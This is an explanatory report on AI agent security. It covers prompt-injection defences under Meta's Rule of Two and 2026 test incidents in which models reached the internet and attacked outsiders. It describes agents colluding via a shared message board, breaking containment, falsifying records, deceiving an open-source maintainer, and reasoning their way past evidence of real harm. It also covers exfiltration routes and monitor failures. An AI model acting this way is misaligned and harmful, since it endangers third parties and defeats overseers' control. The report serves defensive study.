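Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that an agent that needs all three of the rule's properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The Rule of Two is broader than Willison's trifecta because it includes changing state. It covers an agent that deletes a customer database on a stranger's instructions, which the trifecta doesn't cover because the agent hasn't sent any data out.

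The rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) overstates this by labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and posts in public can still spread a scam, even if it has no private data. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so an agent's memory can weaken it. An instruction saved in one session could take effect in the next, when the agent has different access.

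### An email assistant with one part removed

Meta's example, an assistant that summarises new mail from any sender, searches old mail for context, and sends replies, has all three properties. Suppose it belongs to a sales manager, and a stranger emails to ask about prices. In the email, the stranger hides instructions for the assistant to find the latest contract with the firm's biggest customer and send it to them.

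The manager could first remove the untrusted text by letting the assistant open mail only from colleagues. This would block emails sent directly by the stranger, but also enquiries from new customers, which are most of what a sales manager would want help with. The hidden text could still reach the model if a colleague forwarded the stranger's email, and an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could send instructions from there.

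Suppose instead that the assistant reads mail from anyone and can reply, but cannot open old messages, contacts or files, so it has no contract to send. It can thank people for writing and answer questions from a public price list, but it can't tell a customer what the manager promised last week. If hijacked, it could still send insults or a fraudulent payment request in the manager's name.

The third option is to remove the assistant's ability to send email. The assistant reads everything and writes drafts, and the manager sends them. This preserves most of the usefulness and adds one click per reply. The assistant can't send the contract itself, but it might put the contract's terms in a draft that the manager sends without reading, or leave an important message out of the summary. The mail program also has to avoid fetching remote images in drafts and summaries, because a request for an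 image can carry data in its address. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the danger of missing a path like this. According to Cross, it let an injected instruction send data out without the user doing anything.

One compromise between these options is to let the assistant send mail only within the company. This stops the attack and still lets the assistant arrange meetings and pass enquiries to the right department. It is probably the best compromise for an office assistant, as long as nobody's mail automatically forwards to an outside address. Letting the assistant reply only to people who have written to the manager would not stop the attack, because the attacker is one of those people.

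### Training, filters, confirmation and network limits

Training is the only one of these defences that has no downside for the user. Anthropic shows its models injected instructions in simulated web pages and rewards them for handling the attacks correctly (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). When a new attack beats a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library for training later ones. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. It warns that a big collection may contain the same attack many times. A model trained on such a collection could learn to recognise little beyond that attack.

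Filters add a check outside the model. Anthropic's browser product combines a scan of incoming text with auto mode's review of actions, and Anthropic argues that an attacker has to get past both. For Fable 5.1, the benefit of filters varied widely between tests. They stopped every attack in the browser test but made no difference in the computer-control test. In coding, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three quarters, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, so results against fixed attacks deserve little trust.

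User confirmation could stop an attack that fools both the model and the filters, because the manager knows that nobody asked to send the contract to a stranger. But it fails when people approve requests out of habit, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. This is the weak point in the Rule of Two, which relies on supervision for agents that have all three properties.

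Network limits, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and the allowlists in Codex, work even if nobody recognises the attack. They also suit how attacks are changing. According to a summary by the security site Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compares the most effective injections to social engineering (manipulating people) and recommends designing systems to limit the effects of a successful attack.

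Limiting network access makes an agent less useful and protects only against harm that has to cross the network. An agent hijacked offline can still insert a flaw in a program, for example, and the flaw will reach other people when the programmer publishes the program. The security company Sophos similarly describes sandboxing as a way to limit collateral damage. A sensible developer would use training and filters everywhere, and add network limits wherever the agent handles data whose loss would do serious harm.

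### When a permitted destination carries the data

The tests make a good case for partial disconnection. Against a persistent automated attacker, even a model with filters failed at least once in most coding scenarios, so a company protecting valuable secrets should assume that its agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. Blocking the routes by which data could leave prevents theft even when the agent does. But an allowlist does this only if the attacker can't read what the agent sends to the allowed addresses.

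Many useful addresses fail this condition. PolicyLayer lists public pull requests (proposed changes to a project that anyone can see) as one way data can leak. An allowlist that includes a public code-sharing site therefore allows data theft through that site, unless the agent can only download from it or can write only to one private project.

A limit on an agent's connections also has to cover everything the agent can use, including other agents. Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Hidden text on a web page led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and pass them to a second agent, which used its browser to send them to a malicious site. Restricting only the first agent's connections would not have prevented the leak, because the data left through the second agent's browser.

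## What happened when test environments failed to contain models

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real companies or people during tests that should not have affected any outsiders. OpenAI had cut its models off from the internet, but they broke through the restrictions. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its models internet access on purpose.

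All the tests measured hacking ability. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of data on a machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The testers had switched off or weakened the filters that normally stop people from hacking with these models, because testers learn little about what a model could do for a determined attacker if it refuses to attack. The models that reached the internet lacked protections that the public versions have, although Anthropic's models still had their safety training.

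| Test | State of the boundary | What happened outside | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models, July 2026 | Isolation intended; agents got through it by way of a permitted service | Intrusion into Hugging Face, and use of accounts at other services | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Internet open by mistake | 15 systems installed a malicious package; the model entered a security company's database | Anthropic, in a later review |
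| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet open by mistake | Four runs attacked the same real company and took data | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Internet open by mistake | The model broke into one company's web application, then stopped | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Internet open by mistake | The model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic, in a second review |
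| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Internet access granted | 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public project | AISI's security team |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

### A sealed sandbox with one permitted service

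Agents often have to install software to do their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company allowed this without connecting its sandboxes to the internet. It ran its own package service, a store of software that the sandboxes could contact. The service could go online only to download packages, but an agent that can misuse the service can use its internet connection.

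The problems began during training, when agents were given tasks they had no proper way to finish. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them and failed, but left a file behind on the service. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because they all used the same login to install software. By 26 May, partly with the help of the notes, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. The service had become what Lampson called a covert channel between agents that were supposed to be separate.

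Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One of its teams saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the service to communicate and to explore the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded the service, which crashed on 4 July. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not realise how much the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service and a new way to reach the internet through it.

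Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents wrote. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and took some private data. Other agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, nearly eight weeks after agents first got online without permission.

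The test behind the attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the test but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were unintentionally impossible because they specified flaws that nobody can exploit. OpenAI had also trained the main model, an internal prototype, to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to end up on the message board the longer they worked.

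OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them as intended. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

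The message board changed what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others read the board, called the activity unethical and did not take part. In a properly isolated sandbox, each agent would have had to justify the attack to itself without prompting from the others.

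### A connection nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and within two days found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Neither company had noticed the connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't detected the attacks either.

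The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases is a useful check on the method, though a limited one because there were only four.

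The figure of six runs out of 141,006 doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it finds an open connection. That rate could be higher, because many of the runs may have had no open connection, or a target that the model could reach without looking elsewhere.

In each exercise, Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't specify which systems it could attack. The models were in fact able to reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Opus 4.7's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online, broke into its systems and obtained several hundred rows of data. The internal research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one. Mythos 5 published a malicious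 software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that installed it belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. The models mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI's tests had no boundary between the model and the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

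The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better guide than the number of actions. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent.

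In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A public website served the same purpose for these agents as the private service on which OpenAI's agents had built their message board.

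AISI's sandbox worked as intended. It separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the open connection left everyone outside AISI exposed. People outside the institute provided some of the protection. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious and opened a file in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

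### Bad containment or bad behaviour

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model's aims. Claude had received false information about its situation and acted on it. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

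By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but it now identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour, biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed. Most of the new evidence came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether it would act differently.

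Mythos 5 behaved worst. It had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. This suggests Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence but reached the conclusion that let it continue.

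The research model's good conduct was partly luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearly stating what was off limits might well have stopped it.

AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about AISI's own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it attacked were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

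Both explanations can be true, because each incident required a model willing to attack outsiders and a way to reach them. Closing the route would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, since the models only used a connection that was already open. It would also have prevented AISI's, though it would have weakened the test somewhat. OpenAI's case is different because its agents created the route themselves. When a model is able and willing to do that, its access depends partly on its behaviour, so a developer can't treat isolation as a property of the test environment alone.

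The strongest evidence that behaviour matters comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With the same model and tasks, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the reduction may not be as large in every setting.

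Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks leaves a problem at the scale of these tests. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If, for illustration, 5 percent of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure in the research setup, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. Those ten may still be enough to cause a problem if they can leave instructions where other agents will find them. Good instructions make trouble much rarer and isolation limits how far it spreads, which is a reason to use both.

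Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In later tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It is unclear how well these results predict behavior on real systems. In Anthropic's simulation, the models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

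Outside checks are still limited. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the company set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, and AISI also plans to work with METR. In a separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

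### Sandboxes that teach models to escape

A leak during training does more harm than the same leak during a test, because the model may learn from it. Nakano and colleagues had feared this for WebGPT, and OpenAI found several real cases. In one, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for it. The agent searched its environment, discovered that it had far more power over the machine than anyone had intended, used that power to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

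Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better, as did the same model before this training.

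Flawed training environments are common enough to make this a practical worry. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could cheat. It suspects that such flaws contributed to its own incidents. The evidence for that is weaker than for OpenAI's model, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Biased reasoning did appear in training transcripts, but it did not become more frequent as training went on.

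If leaks and impossible tasks teach a model to look for ways out, then how well the training sandbox is sealed affects how well every later sandbox works. When a task is impossible, training rewards a model that finds a hidden way out of the sandbox, while a model in a sealed sandbox learns little except that some tasks can't be done.

### New rules for dangerous tests

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found signs of internet access. It also paused the riskier parts of its models' trial-and-error training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training too, and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October.

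Anthropic published the most detailed new rules on 31 August and asked every organisation to accept them before testing Anthropic's unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards. By default, the test runs in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. An automatic monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

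Two of the rules depend less on engineering. Before a test, testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first, because the model may be better than they are at finding flaws. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox has a flaw, while a false statement of fact gives the model a reason to doubt everything else about the setting.

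To address the way its boundary failed, OpenAI removed the package service from the research sandboxes. It also barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of pages. Two independent layers of network controls now enforce this limit. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to finish it.

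AISI staff must now "actively justify" granting internet access rather than allow it by default. The institute also promised more precise network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adopts the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This principle is hard to meet, as OpenAI had intended much the same in July and failed.

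Live monitoring is the change that would most clearly have helped all three organisations, because each learned of the attacks late. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. But alerts only help if someone acts on them, and in June the people who received one let the test continue.

Monitors also have weaknesses. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to several monitors, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and classified the target as simulated. OpenAI's agents mostly wrote down exactly what they were doing, which makes them much easier to monitor, but some looked for ways to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about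 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

### What a sealed test can miss

The main objection to sealing every test is that it may understate what a model can do. Real attackers have internet access. If a model fails a sealed test because it couldn't download a common tool, its developer may underestimate how dangerous it is and release it with weak safeguards. AISI considered this when it left the connection open. Even after its incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

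Controlled access can recover much of the realism. Testers can put the likely tools in the sandbox beforehand, supply stored copies of web pages, or allow a short list of addresses. The model then mainly lacks resources the testers didn't foresee. This will matter most for the strongest models, which are the most likely to find a use for such resources. Each permitted service is also a possible way out, as OpenAI's package service was, so controlled access needs the same hostile testing as the sandbox around it. Anthropic's rules allow tests with a live connection if Anthropic and the outside testers decide that they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope.

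It is harder to measure how a model behaves in a sealed test. A model that has spent hours in an artificial network has good reason to think its targets are artificial, so it may treat them differently from real people. Testers can't settle the question by letting it attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5's record supports this, since the model gave the same excuse when its targets were real.

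When testing unreleased models without their filters, keeping the internet off by default seems right, even if it makes the results less accurate. A developer can allow for underestimating a model's abilities by using a safety buffer like the one Davidson and colleagues proposed. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no such protection and had never agreed to take part in a test.

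## Reported misuse with and without tools

In the test incidents of 2026, models attacked outsiders without anyone ordering them to. People also misuse models deliberately. The companies that run the models can see much of this misuse and have published some of the cases. In some cases a person used what the model wrote, in others a person shared the work with a model that had tools, and in others an agent did most of the work. Sorting the cases this way helps show which offenders needed a connected model and which could have managed with text.

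### People who used what the model wrote

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose accounts the company banned in October 2026. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI still put the campaign in Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far such operations spread, the first it had disrupted at that level.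 The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Few real people reacted to them, and Anthropic put the campaign in Category 2. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August also seems to have reached only small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The campaigns in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people used state media, including broadcast radio. Reach seems to depend much more on outlets and contacts than on the amount of text, and a model without tools can supply the text.

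Fraud also depends heavily on writing. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes criminals in Cambodia who used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. According to FBI figures in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, AI-driven scams made up about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. The true share may be higher, since many victims can't tell whether a criminal used AI. The figures also include scams that used cloned voices, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so they don't measure the effect of language models alone.

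The largest text-only fraud in Anthropic's report involved a Chinese app studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. Claude needed no tools for this, because the studio's own software delivered its messages. The studio hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls.

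Some users of these apps told Claude about serious illness or acute distress, and it stayed in character. Chatbot companies have also been sued over psychological harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversation with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how many people it harmed. Harm of this kind comes from the conversation itself, so removing the model's browser would not prevent it.

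Biology is less clear. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help with either medicine or weapons, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. People still had to do the laboratory work, which is where the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had struggled. In another case, Anthropic's filters limited Claude's help by restricting what the stronger models would discuss. This kept the researcher on the weakest models for several weeks, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. Taking away tools would have made much less difference, since most of the help was with planning, analysis and writing.

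### Tools that did part of the work

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the operation affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health care providers, government bodies and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude acted directly on the victims' networks and helped decide which data to take and how much to demand.

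A text-only model could have given the same advice if the criminal had pasted in the stolen files, but the criminal would have had to enter every command by hand and copy back every result, for 17 organisations in a month. Tools saved most of this labour. They probably also reduced the skill required somewhat, since the criminal didn't need to understand every result before continuing.

In other cases, people used a coding agent to build something they then operated themselves. A group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to work on guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group had a working weapon. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence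 service. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

An agent running code offline could have done much of this programming, but not the extortion, because an offline agent can't enter another organisation's network.

Even among hackers, the most common use of AI doesn't strictly require tools. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, which a chatbot can write for someone else to test and run. However, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised AI to carry out an operation, and organising AI in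 this way does depend on tools.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of an agent doing most of the work is a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently. The attackers had given it a false account of the work's purpose. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into only a handful. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

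Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also acknowledges that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Suppose an attack would take people 100 hours, and the model does 90 percent of the work. The people then need only ten hours, so they can carry out ten attacks in the time one used to take. If they need another ten hours to check the model's claims, they can carry out five. If the model does 80 percent of the work and the checking takes just as long, they can carry out about three. The benefit to attackers therefore depends heavily on the share of the work the model does and on how often it is wrong.

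Outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Some asked why attackers should get so much more out of Claude than ordinary users, who often found it evasive or unreliable. Others pointed out that few of the attacks had worked, and that the group relied on widely available software that attackers had long used to automate their work. Critics also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same group.

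The objection about automation is a good one, because counting steps understates the contribution of the person who picks the target and decides whether to continue. A program that tries thousands of connections performs nearly all the steps in an attack, but nobody would credit it with 90 percent of the operation. However, Claude could, at least some of the time, read an unfamiliar system and decide what to try next, which an ordinary scanner can't do.

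### Agents in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the 2025 case look less exceptional. The company found that every kind of attacker it investigated had adopted the same approach, and it published technical traces for many cases. Most of the hacking operations in the report used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack.

One set of cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same person also collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

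A politically motivated hacker who worked alone kept a list of 42 targets, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker combined the stolen data with older leaks to build a search engine for looking up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used in a mass attack on privacy.

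Government warnings became more urgent in the autumn. On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Companies were finding many more software flaws, although experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities.

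On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US government's cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI did not name any victims or give the number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

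The British and American agencies partly agree with the sceptics of 2025. Agents mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. But a familiar attack can do a lot more damage when one person can try it on many organisations at once.

### Cheap models and resold access

The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers with such a framework already have their tools, so limits that AI companies put on their own products don't affect them.

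Frameworks are also hard to withdraw. Much of the official concern is about Artex, an open-source program for testing an organisation's security, which attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July 2026. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October but kept spreading. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed online, 90 percent of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

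Resellers let people use a company's best public models without revealing their identities to the company. Some resellers open thousands of accounts under false names, and others sell access stolen from legitimate customers. The political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access, so the victims paid for the computing and the requests appeared to come from them. After Anthropic banned one reseller platform for biologists, its operator returned within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

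Some companies use resold access to copy the model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of collecting Claude's answers and reasoning to train its own models. Copying needs only text, although much of what Alibaba wanted was Claude's skill as an agent. Anthropic's research found that copying can transfer dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in presenting copying as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

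### Speed, scale and skill

| | People used the text | Tools did part of the work | Agents did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually limited by people and outlets, though software can send messages around the clock | Limited by how quickly a person gives directions | Some thefts took only hours |
| Scale | Very large for conversation, with at least 25,000 dating-app users in two weeks; often small for propaganda | At least 17 organisations in about a month for one criminal | About 200 customers of one software provider; up to dozens of victims at once for one person |
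| Skill the person needed | Little technical skill, but often contacts, staff or a laboratory | Enough to direct the work and use the result | Enough to set up the agents, choose targets and judge what they found |

Tools most clearly affected how fast hacking could be done and how many people it took. They had much less effect on the scale of harm done through conversation, because a text-only model can talk to thousands of people at once if someone else's software delivers the messages.

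Greater autonomy didn't always mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly lowers the cost of an attack, so criminals have reason to attack organisations they would previously have ignored. More small organisations may then become victims, even if the worst attack does no more harm than before.

Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases only partly support this. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations included two undergraduates, but both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. Unlike the uplift trials, case reports have no comparison group, so nobody knows what these students would have achieved without Claude.

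### Which cases become public

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish, and Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A criminal who asks a chatbot to improve an ordinary scam email is unlikely to appear in such a report. Cases involving agents therefore probably make up a larger share of these reports than of misuse overall.

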